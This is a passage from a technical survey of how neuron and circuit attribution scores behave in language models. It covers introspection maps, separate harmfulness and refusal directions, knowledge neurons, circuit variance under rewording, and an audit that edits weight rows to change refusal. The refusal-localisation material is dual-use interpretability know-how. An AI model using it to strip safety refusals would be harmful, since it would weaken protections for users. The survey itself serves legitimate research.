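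The order of the tokens limits what information the model could gather at each peak. Positions 106 and 113 come before the question about the trial, so they cannot hold information about it. They could hold information from the explanation of the experiment, or traces of the injected vector if the researchers added it there. Only "model" at position 139 comes late enough to combine the question with evidence of an injection.

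The target makes a formatting effect more likely because the scripted answer is short and flat, so anything that pushes the model toward plain statements lowers the loss. Gemma's own reports can be effusive, and one for "chocolate" begins "Oh... oh wow." A vector trained on the same scripts cut the length of the model's answers on two question-answering benchmarks by about half. The researchers think the short scripts probably caused this. A role name that influences the style of the answer could get a high score in the same way.

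What a peak in the maps means also depends on the type of score. Another appendix in the paper defines "gradient attribution" as the gradient alone, without the activation. If the maps use this definition, a peak shows where a change would affect the answer, even if the injection changes nothing there. The researchers also developed a score that avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by the rate at which the activation changes with the injection's strength. A formatting token that responds the same way with or without an injection then scores zero.

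The scripted answer also combines two behaviours, reporting a thought and naming it. In a separate experiment, the researchers isolated naming by prefilling the answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". They studied features from transcoders, networks that re-express an MLP block's computation using many units, most of them inactive. Ablating up to 200 features that promote "No" cut the rate of reported thoughts from 39.5% to 10.1%, but correct naming after the prefilled text fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. These features therefore look much more important when the target is the first word of the answer than when it is the concept's name, a few tokens later.

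Tests with other dialogue formats suggest that the role names help but are not essential. The model reported injected thoughts less often when the researchers either removed the chat template, leaving the conversation as plain text, or removed all the role labels. In both cases, it still reported them in a significant share of trials, without false positives. A more direct test would replace the activations at position 139 with those from a run without an injection, then compare the effect with that of the same replacement at an ordinary word.

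### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Two studies of refusal compare the request with the template tokens after it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt. In the green tea prompt, these tokens are the full stop at position 15 and the line breaks at position 20.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* collected internal states at the end of the request and at the end of the prompt, using harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. These formed two clusters at each position. The researchers then added the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the mistakes tended to fall closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness, while at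 the end of the prompt they fell closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour. The researchers also checked neighbouring positions and found grouping by harmfulness only at the last token of the request, according to their post about the paper.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the states at the end of the request. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two, the researchers asked models whether a prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless prompts, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

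The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous by itself, because "No" is the right answer for a harmless prompt but also a word that the refusal direction might promote. In an example with a harmful prompt, Zhao and colleagues show that the refusal direction changes the correct "Certainly" to "No". So the refusal direction seems to promote "No" whether or not it is correct, while the harmfulness direction changes the answer about harm.

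The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so a neuron whose output lies along the harmfulness direction would add little directly along the refusal direction. It could still receive some score under a refusal target because of its effects through later layers. To find such a neuron, the researcher would have to read activations at the request as well as at the end of the prompt.

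Clustering shows what information is present at a token, but not whether later tokens use it. Leong and colleagues tested this in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They first measured how strongly the last token attended to the request and to the post-instruction tokens. On harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request to the template. For example, one head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attended to "tea" on a harmless request but to the template token "assistant" on a harmful one. The drop for the request and the rise for the template are largely the same finding, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1.

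Their patching test gives stronger evidence. An attention head carries information from each earlier token as a list of numbers called a value vector. Leong and colleagues took the value vectors that the last token receives from either the template or the request in a harmful prompt, and replaced them with those from the paired harmless prompt. They measured the effect with a linear score on the final layer, which separated harmful from harmless prompts with 98.7% accuracy. Replacing the template's values in a small number of heads moved the score substantially toward the harmless side. Replacing the request's values had little effect, and in most models it was still far less effective even when they patched many more heads.

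The request still matters. The template tokens are identical in both prompts, so any difference in their values must have come from the request through earlier layers. The patch changed only what the last token read, so when the researchers replaced the request's values, information already copied to the template stayed in place. The template therefore seems to relay information from the request to the last token. However, the linear score may partly measure harmfulness rather than refusal, because it comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, not refused prompts with answered ones.

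Given these results, gathering is a plausible explanation for the peak at "model" in position 139, since this token has the same function in Gemma's template as "assistant" has in Llama's. The results don't explain the peaks before the question, but they do suggest that a study of refusal should score the request, its last token and the post-instruction tokens separately.

Safety training could change this division. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that strengthens safety by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions across positions in the prompt and the answer. Different positions may matter in a model trained this way, so the choice of positions needs checking again.

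### Combining a neuron's scores

Scoring at several positions gives each neuron several scores, but a ranking needs one score per neuron. The table shows two invented neurons that matter at two tokens.

| Neuron | First token | Second token | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Neuron Q ranks first on the signed sum, but P ranks first on the absolute sum and on the maximum. Each method estimates something different. If a₁ and a₂ are a neuron's activations at the two tokens, the Taylor approximation for setting both to zero is

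m(a₁, a₂) − m(0, 0) ≈ a₁ × dm/da₁ + a₂ × dm/da₂

The signed sum predicts that ablating P at both tokens would lower the target by only 0.1, because the two effects nearly cancel. The maximum estimates the largest effect of ablating the neuron at a single token, 0.8 for P. The absolute sum doesn't correspond to any one ablation, but it shows that P is influential at one or more tokens.

The signed sum is the right choice for a researcher who plans to ablate neurons at every position, but it is less reliable for neurons like P, because small errors matter more when effects nearly cancel. Keeping the positions separate is better for finding out how a neuron works, because a single number can't show both effects if P promotes refusal at a word in the request and opposes it at "assistant".

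Signed sums over positions make sense within one layer. In the steering attribution method from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the scores for all the features and tokens in a layer, plus an error term, add up to the total effect of the injection. Adding scores from different layers would count some effects twice, because an early layer affects the output partly through later layers.

Averaging over positions makes a neuron's score depend on prompt length. A neuron that scores 1 at one token and 0 everywhere else averages 0.05 over a 20-token prompt, but 0.005 over a 200-token prompt. If the harmful requests in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, the difference in length alone can change the ranking.

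### Choosing the best position fairly

Taking each neuron's highest score over all positions, so as not to miss any effect, favours neurons that score high by chance. Suppose a neuron has no real effect, and chance variation between prompts gives its average score at each position a standard deviation of 0.1. At a position chosen in advance, its expected score is 0. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, its highest score will average about 0.19 over 20 positions and about 0.27 over 200. It would then typically rank above a neuron with a real effect of 0.15 scored at a position chosen in advance.

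Searching over neurons adds to the problem. With 460,000 neurons and 20 positions, there are 9.2 million scores, and under the same assumptions the highest would be about 0.53 even if no neuron had any effect.

The remedy is to choose each neuron's position on one set of prompts and compute its score at that position on another. The errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so the useless neuron's expected score returns to 0, while the real effect's stays at 0.15. Choosing one position for all neurons, such as "assistant", causes less bias because there are far fewer options, but checking the scores on a second set is still worthwhile.

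*EmoRSS* uses this kind of split, although it studies directions and features instead of neurons. It divides 512 requests evenly into a discovery set and a validation set, and uses the discovery set to choose the layer and the refusal direction, always reading activations at the last token of the prompt. It also reserves a quarter of its emotional wording templates for validation, so the test covers unfamiliar wording as well as new requests.

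Every trial in the introspection study used the same conversation, apart from the trial number. Repeating the analysis with different conversations would show whether the peaks follow the role names or depend on the surrounding text. This matters more than repeating it with new concepts. The study has 100 concepts outside the 400 in its maps that could serve as a second set, but averaging over 400 already makes chance an unlikely explanation for the peaks.

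## Rewording the prompt: facts in BERT and grammar in GPT-2

Checking a ranking on a second set of prompts guards against chance results, but if both sets use the same sentence template, such as "The capital of [country] is", neurons that respond to that phrasing will score highly in both. To find out whether neurons still score highly when the wording changes, a researcher has to score them on several phrasings and compare the results.

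### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In an early attempt, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts in BERT. This 2018 Google model fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and its attention runs in both directions, so the blank can be anywhere in the sentence. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank, and looked for the neurons behind the answer "Dublin".

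Their target was the probability of the correct word at the blank, and they scored only the neurons at that position, 3,072 in each of 12 layers. They used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and 20 steps.

They expected some high-scoring neurons to reflect the grammar or vocabulary of a prompt and not the fact itself. To remove these, they used a dataset with about nine wordings per fact and kept only the neurons that recurred:

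1. Score every neuron on each wording.
2. For each wording, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep the neurons that pass on more than 70% of the wordings.
4. Raise or lower the 70% in steps of five points until facts of that type have between two and five neurons on average.

This left 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues selected neurons by activation alone and applied the same filter, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. Pairs of facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs of different types.

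The filter's fourth step produces a short list even when no neurons recur reliably. In a later replication on six types of fact, the final threshold ranged from about 52% to 81% of wordings, so at the low end a neuron could be missing for nearly half of them and still pass.

Every wording of a fact also has the same answer, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any sentence passes the rewording test as easily as one that links Ireland to its capital. Dai and colleagues found that the neurons were more active on web texts that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact (0.485 on average) than on texts that mention only the subject (0.019). But they blanked out the answer in the texts that contained it and a random word in the others, so a neuron that only promotes the answer could produce the same difference.

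### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that they don't. Part of their case is that the same procedure works just as well for grammar. They blanked out the determiner in sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where "those" has to agree with "horses". They put each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun into 1,000 different sentences. One neuron passed the filter for every combination with "these" or "those". Another passed for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither neuron passed for determiners of the opposite number.

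Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which had not been used in the search. It made "scattered" less likely too. That word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

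Niu and colleagues also object that the effects are too small. Suppressing the determiner neurons lowered the share of sentences in which BERT preferred the right determiner from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop in the four tests they list. For facts, they cite another group's attempts to change a model's answers by editing knowledge neurons, which succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They also show that edited facts often fail to carry over to synonyms or to the reversed statement, but they tested this on ROME, a method that rewrites a layer's weights, so the results provide little evidence about neurons found with gradients.

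The critique undermines the word "knowledge" more than it undermines the score. The score estimates a change in probability, and suppressing the neurons does change the probability. Whether the top answer changes also depends on how far ahead it was. If "Dublin" starts with a probability of 0.8 and loses 29% of that, it falls to 0.57 and is still the top answer. The result for the plural neuron even held across 1,000 different contexts. This was an easy test, though, because the determiner and its noun stayed side by side while the rest of the sentence changed.

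### One fact, different neurons

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. They defend neurons as a unit of study but reject the assumption that each fact has one fixed set of them. In GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found the neurons separately for each wording. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one wording divided by the number found for at least one. If three wordings give the sets {A, B}, {A, C} and {D, E}, one neuron out of five recurs, so the score is 0.2.

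Chen and colleagues classed 77% of the facts in Llama 3 as inconsistent under all three attribution methods. This figure depends on the threshold they chose, but consistency was low on both sides of it, averaging only 0.16 to 0.19 for the facts they classed as consistent and 0.03 for the others.

They then erased inconsistent facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. The table shows how well this worked on the other wordings of each fact, from 0 to 1, and the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

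| Model | Success, neurons from one wording | Success, neurons from all wordings | Perplexity rise, one wording | Perplexity rise, all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 6% | 202% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.11 | 0.45 | 3% | 150% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.40 | 5% | 105% |

Erasing the neurons found with one wording succeeded between 34% and 50% of the time on that wording but barely affected the others. Erasing the neurons from all the wordings worked better but damaged the model. In a separate test, changing only the neurons shared by the other wordings had little effect on an inconsistent fact.

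Token position may explain part of this result. BERT's blank is the same token in every wording, but a Llama prompt ends with whatever word comes before the answer, such as "is" or "of". In the Pythia-1b agreement circuit, neurons that worked after a noun worked much less well after an adverb, and something similar could be happening here.

### Agreement without gradients

The attribution methods could be at fault, so measurements that don't use gradients are a useful check. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) patched single units of GPT-2's hidden state, which are coarser than MLP neurons, using pairs of sentences in which one had a singular subject and the other a plural one.

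Using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, they found two distinct mechanisms for agreement, one of which was active only when the verb came straight after its subject. Structures that people would consider similar also shared more of their most important units. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) again reports two patterns across layers, in several languages and kinds of model.

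The units look steadier in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, by Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025). For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they used 1,000 sentence pairs to select the 1% of residual-stream units whose activations differed most in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They tested seven models. Units selected on one half of the pairs overlapped by 63% to 95% with units selected on the other half. In a control with no grammatical difference, the overlap was about 1%.

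Both halves test the same construction, however, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of resampling. Comparing tests of subject-verb agreement that use different constructions is closer to rewording. Those tests shared about 40% of their units on average. The 40% is a fraction of one test's units, and it corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.25, which divides the shared units by all the units in either set.

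### How much circuits vary

The most detailed studies of stability score edges instead of neurons. They apply to neurons only by analogy, because an edge can disappear from a circuit while the components at both ends remain. For example, component A might feed C and B feed D with one wording, while A feeds D and B feeds C with another. The two circuits share no edges, but they contain the same four components.

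In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and measure its variance. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks: verb agreement, sentences like Nanda's about John and Mary, and completing a range of years.

One experiment kept the data fixed and changed the method. It used seven combinations of estimator, pooling rule (sum or median) and replacement activation (from a partner prompt or an average), and compared each resulting circuit with a "median circuit" computed from all seven. In the chat version of Llama, the lowest overlap was 0.086 for the year ranges and 0.071 for the names. For verb agreement, no overlap fell below 0.53.

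The two low figures come from tiny circuits. For the year ranges, the circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared 3. Even if the larger circuit had contained the whole of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36. For the names, the circuits had 9 and 6 edges and shared 1. The name circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on about 69% of the prompts, so neither captured the behaviour well, and the low overlap between them is not very informative. The year-range circuits differed from the full model on only about 20%.

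Méloux and colleagues also varied the data. The average overlap was 0.561 when they redrew the prompts 100 times with replacement, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. The higher overlap doesn't necessarily mean that rewording is less disruptive than resampling. They didn't paraphrase the agreement sentences, so the two averages cover different tasks, and paraphrases that stay close to the original would also give a high overlap.

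Some of the variation exists in the model itself. When they measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

### Steadier scores with conductance

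In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish resampling variance, which comes from drawing new prompts of the same kind, from rephrasing variance, which comes from changing the template. They reduce resampling variance by replacing integrated gradients with conductance, a measure Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed for hidden units.

Both conductance and the version of integrated gradients they replace move the input from the partner prompt to the original in equal steps. They differ in how they weight the gradients along the way:

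integrated gradients = (total change in a) × (average of dm/da)

conductance = sum over steps of (change in a during the step) × dm/da

Suppose the target is the smaller of the activation a and 3, and the input moves in two equal steps. In the first, a rises from 0 to 3 and the gradient is 1. In the second, a rises from 3 to 4 and the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in a by the average gradient, giving 4 × 0.5 = 2. Conductance multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results, giving 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, which is the true change in the target. Integrated gradients is wrong here because equal steps in the input produce unequal steps in the activation. Dai and colleagues avoided this error by moving the activation in equal steps.

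Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by their true effects. Integrated gradients can get the order wrong. In their counterexample, it scores a branch with an effect of 2/3 about 11% higher than one with an effect of 1.

To test conductance, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set and compared the resulting circuits, keeping the templates separate. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, conductance circuits overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more. They weren't consistently more faithful, though, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. Both methods also used 200 steps per prompt, which loses much of the speed that makes gradient scores attractive.

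### Two groups of sentence templates

Using conductance didn't stop the results from changing when prompts were reworded. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written in various templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to their templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group.

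They also show that a circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. One prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other was "The teachers the parent", which might continue with "likes". The two prompts' circuits had an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, but with only the first prompt's circuit active, the wrong forms led by 0.22. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, where the right forms led by 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model.

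These sentences may need different edges because the noun that governs the verb is in a different place in each. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last token, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the sentence about senators, attention has to carry the noun's number forward from the start. Finlayson and colleagues found a similar division between adjacent and separated subjects.

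Wu and colleagues argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because there is no limit to the number of possible templates. An intervention that works on the known templates could then fail on a new one. They see this as a shortcoming of current models, since a person can handle all the wordings with one procedure.

One possible remedy is sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero and produces smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues tested code models trained this way. One had 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million and performed about as well as a dense model. In a task about closing a Python string with the right quotation mark, the average overlap between templates was 0.369 in the dense model and 0.312 in the sparse one. In a task about "else" and "elif", it was 0.393 in the dense model and 0.392 in the sparse one. Leaving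 even fewer nonzero weights increased the overlap between templates, but also between different tasks. The sparser models may therefore have been reusing a few parts for every task rather than learning a procedure for each.

### Studying each template separately

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) study how circuits vary with a prompt's wording. They trace a circuit for each prompt, group similar circuits and choose one representative from each group. Their method finds the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does, but it doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to produce its output, so it gives little information about neurons.

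The test sentences were about two people and came in 15 wordings, each with two possible orders of the names. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed just two groups, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording. There can therefore be far fewer groups than wordings, but this depends on the model.

Franco and colleagues also found that the two groups in GPT-2 shared important components. One attention head copied the right name to the output in both, but it received different signals. When the right name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The two circuits therefore look quite different when compared by their signals or edges, even though a list of components would include this head for both.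 Neuron lists might change less than edge lists for the same reason, although Chen and colleagues found that they can also change a great deal.

Studying each template separately describes the tested prompts more accurately, but it doesn't answer Wu and colleagues' concern about untested wordings. A new template might belong to an existing group or need a group of its own.

### Noise, different parts or several sufficient sets

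Overlap may be low because the scores are noisy, because the model uses different parts for different wordings, or because several sets of parts are each enough to produce the behaviour.

Gradient estimates are noisy, varying more between prompts than exact effects do, but noise doesn't fully explain why circuits differ. It would make them differ about as much within a group of templates as between groups, and in GPT-2 Small they differ far more between groups. Finlayson and colleagues also found two mechanisms without using gradients.

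Chen and colleagues' erasure test supports the view that the model uses different parts for different wordings. Erasing the neurons found for one wording often removed the fact for that wording but not for others, so the others didn't depend on those neurons. The circuit that reversed the verb preference in Wu and colleagues' example also supports this view, although the example is only one pair of prompts.

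The year-range circuits are better evidence that several sets can be sufficient, because they came from the same prompts and wording cannot explain their differences. They shared only 3 edges, yet each differed from the full model on about 20% of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues point out that more data would reduce noise but might never single out one circuit, because several could fit equally well.

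### What averaging and filtering lose

Researchers usually combine results from different wordings of a prompt by averaging the scores or by keeping only the neurons that recur. The invented example below shows how each method can mislead.

| Neuron | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Wordings with a score above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
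| S | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 2 |

Averaging puts S first, although R matters most for wording 1. It puts T last because T's effects cancel, although T is the most influential neuron for the other three wordings. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If 70% of the prompts use wording 1 and 10% use each of the others, the averages become 0.7 for R, 0.48 for T and 0.3 for S, so S drops from first to last.

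A filter like Dai and colleagues' keeps only S. It removes neurons specific to one phrasing, but in doing so it discards most of what produces the answer. On wording 1, S contributes 0.3 of the three scores' total of 2.1. This would explain why changing only the shared neurons had so little effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Neurons that recur across rewordings may also be the least specific. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" recurs in every rewording of a question about Ireland's capital, and a neuron that promotes "I" could do the same for a harmful request without responding to harm.

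As a compromise, Chen and colleagues propose ranking neurons by their average score across wordings minus a multiple of the standard deviation. In Llama 3, this raised the success of erasure on other wordings from 0.04 to 0.30. It increased perplexity by 9%, compared with 105% from erasing every wording's neurons. But a neuron like R still ranks low because its score varies so much.

By keeping a separate ranking for each template, a researcher preserves R and T and can see which neurons the templates share. The researcher can then ablate the chosen neurons on a template that wasn't used to choose them. If the behaviour changes there too, the neurons matter beyond the wordings used to find them.

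## An audit of scores for refusal in four chat models

Testing neurons on new wordings shows whether a ranking holds up, but not whether another scoring method would have picked better neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods by using each one to choose parts of a model, setting those parts to zero and measuring the effect, first on the model's general command of language and then on refusal.

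The audit's results apply only indirectly to gradient-times-activation scoring. The audit tested integrated gradients, with 16 steps from a baseline of zero, and a form of LRP, but not the plain product of gradient and activation. It also defines a "neuron" as a row of a weight matrix, not a hidden unit of an MLP block.

### Rows and neurons

Each row of a weight matrix produces one output number. Setting the row to zero, along with any bias term, fixes that output at zero for every token of every prompt. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has four weight matrices in its attention block and three in its MLP block. Together, these matrices have about 1.38 million rows across all layers, three times the number of neurons.

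Some rows correspond directly to neurons in the usual sense. A neuron's activation is the product of a gate term and an up term, and each term comes from its own row, so zeroing either row has the same effect as ablating the neuron, and each neuron appears in the ranking twice. Zeroing a row of the down projection removes the whole MLP block's contribution to one of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, and with it a small part of every neuron's output.

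### A stable ranking of the wrong rows

For the language test, Eswar and colleagues scored the rows of five base models on 128 short Wikipedia passages, using the next-token loss as the target. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked rows and measured perplexity on other passages. If a ranking is good, zeroing these rows barely raises perplexity.

The audit compared the gradient-based methods with simpler ones. Mean activation ranks rows by the average size of their output, and Wanda multiplies the size of each weight in a row by the typical size of its input. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact.

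| Ranking method | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP, ranks averaged | 0.945 | 66 |

Mean activation gave nearly the same ranking from 8 passages as from 128, but zeroing the rows it ranked lowest left Llama no better at predicting text than guessing evenly among its roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

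The ranking by mean activation is stable because the typical size of a row's output varies little between texts, so a few passages are enough to measure it. But a row with a small output can have a large effect, and activation alone also did badly in Dhamdhere and colleagues' ablation test. A stable ranking only shows that more data of the same kind wouldn't change it much. LRP had the least stable ranking in the table, yet its lowest-ranked rows were far safer to remove than mean activation's.

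Eswar and colleagues also report a "validity gap", which is the perplexity after zeroing the highest-ranked 30% of rows minus the perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30%. The gap is hard to interpret because zeroing the top rows destroys the model under every ranking, and the exact perplexity of a destroyed model means little. The damage from zeroing the lowest-ranked rows is a better guide than the gap, which makes mean activation look successful at about +791,000.

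One of their controls weakens the result for LRP. When they zeroed as many random rows in each layer as LRP had selected, perplexity rose to 459, less than the 830 for LRP's own rows. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 649 for the random rows and 724 for LRP's. LRP's advantage over fully random rows therefore came from how many rows it took from each layer, and its selection within layers didn't help. Selection within layers did help for integrated gradients, which had a perplexity of 98 in Llama, compared with 1,301 for its matched random rows. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the choice of layers doesn't explain the advantage of gradient-based scores, but they compare both controls with the averaged ranking, which had a perplexity of 66.

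### Scoring rows for refusal

The refusal test used chat versions of three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B. The prompts covered hate, crime, adult content, and medical and legal matters. They come from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a way for an operator to choose which topics a model refuses. Lee and colleagues note that medical advice may be harmful in one setting but essential in another, such as a medical chatbot. A model that answers most of the "harmful" medical and legal prompts therefore isn't necessarily unsafe.

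Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows separately for each topic:

1. Take 64 harmful prompts and 64 matched harmless ones. At the last position of each, compute the refusal margin, which compares the logits of tokens that open refusals, such as "Unfortunately", with those of tokens that open helpful answers, such as "Sure".
2. Score each row's contribution to the margin with integrated gradients or LRP.
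3. Keep only the negative scores, which belong to rows that favour compliance. Average their sizes over the harmful prompts and, separately, over the harmless ones.
4. Convert each average to a percentile within the row's layer, from 0 to 1. Subtract the harmless percentile from the harmful one.
5. Subtract a penalty, which is a constant λ times the row's percentile for importance to ordinary text.
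6. Zero the rows with the highest results.

The invented example below uses λ = 0.5.

| Row | Percentile, harmful prompts | Percentile, harmless prompts | Percentile, ordinary text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| F | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.40 | −0.18 |
| G | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Row F pushes most strongly towards compliance on harmful prompts, but it does almost the same on harmless ones, so the subtraction removes it. Row G has the same contrast as row E but ranks lower because it is penalised for its role in ordinary language. Without the penalty, many of the highest-ranked rows were like G, and zeroing them greatly increased the model's perplexity.

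The method scores both kinds of prompt relative to zero and compares the rankings afterwards, so the subtraction is not equivalent to using the matched harmless prompt as the baseline. A row with the same output on both prompts can get a high result if its gradient differs between them, but it would score zero if the harmless prompt were the baseline.

Zeroing rows that favour compliance should make the model refuse more. The experiment doesn't test whether the scores can also find rows that favour refusal, which are the rows most studies of refusal look for.

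### Maxima or means

Eswar and colleagues define the refusal margin in two ways. In their main text, it is the highest refusal logit minus the highest compliance logit, but in their algorithm it is the mean refusal logit minus the mean compliance logit. They don't state which version produced the results, and the two can rank rows differently.

Suppose the refusal tokens are "I", with a logit of 10, and "Unfortunately", with a logit of 4. One row raises the logit of "I" by 1, and another raises that of "Unfortunately" by 1. If the margin is computed from maxima, the first row adds 1 to it and the second adds nothing. If it is computed from means, each row adds 0.5, although the second barely changes how the answer is likely to begin.

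The actual sets each contain the first tokens of up to 40 phrases. If a set has 40 different tokens, the mean gives the most likely one only a fortieth of the weight, so rows that affect improbable openings could dominate the ranking. If the maximum is used instead, the highest token can change between prompts or partway along the path that integrated gradients follows, so the method may average and compare scores for different tokens.

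### Refusal after zeroing the rows

For each model, method and topic, Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of λ and the share of rows to zero. They kept the combination that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts, among those where the model refused at most 10% of the matched harmless prompts and its perplexity was at most 100. They identified refusals with a classifier, a small language model trained for that task.

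Before editing, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for harmful prompts ranged from 2.4% on legal matters to 48.8% on hate. After the edits based on integrated gradients, LRP or their averaged ranks, it refused 82% to 95% of the harmful prompts about hate and crime. It refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts on these topics, and its perplexity rose by only 2 to 4.

These edits are much larger than the circuit of about 200 neurons that accounted for verb agreement. The edits based on LRP for hate and crime zeroed 2% of the rows, or about 27,500. Those based on integrated gradients zeroed 0.5%, or about 6,900.

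Scoring by mean activation lowered refusal on hate from 48.8% to 12.4%, the opposite of what was intended. Almost none of the rows it selected differed much between harmful and harmless prompts, and Eswar and colleagues think some of them support refusal. Activations can be more useful when they are compared directly between prompts. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, introduce contrastive neuron attribution, which locates refusal-related neurons from differences in average activation, without gradients.

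Eswar and colleagues also report that refusal is concentrated in the MLP blocks, because 77.6% of the rows LRP scored highest in Llama 3.1 8B came from gate and up projections. That is only slightly more than the 67% or so that a random choice would give, since these projections contain two thirds of all the rows in the model.

### Random rows from the same layers

Eswar and colleagues repeated the layer-matched control to check that the choice of rows mattered, and not just the choice of layers. For each topic, they randomly selected rows three times, each time taking as many from each layer as LRP had. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful prompts.

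| Topic | Share of rows zeroed | LRP's rows | Random rows, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

LRP failed this comparison in the language test but clearly passes it here. Its figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 36 settings, apparently chosen on the same test prompts. But neighbouring settings usually came within 10 to 20 percentage points of the best one, so selection alone cannot explain the 54-point gap on hate.

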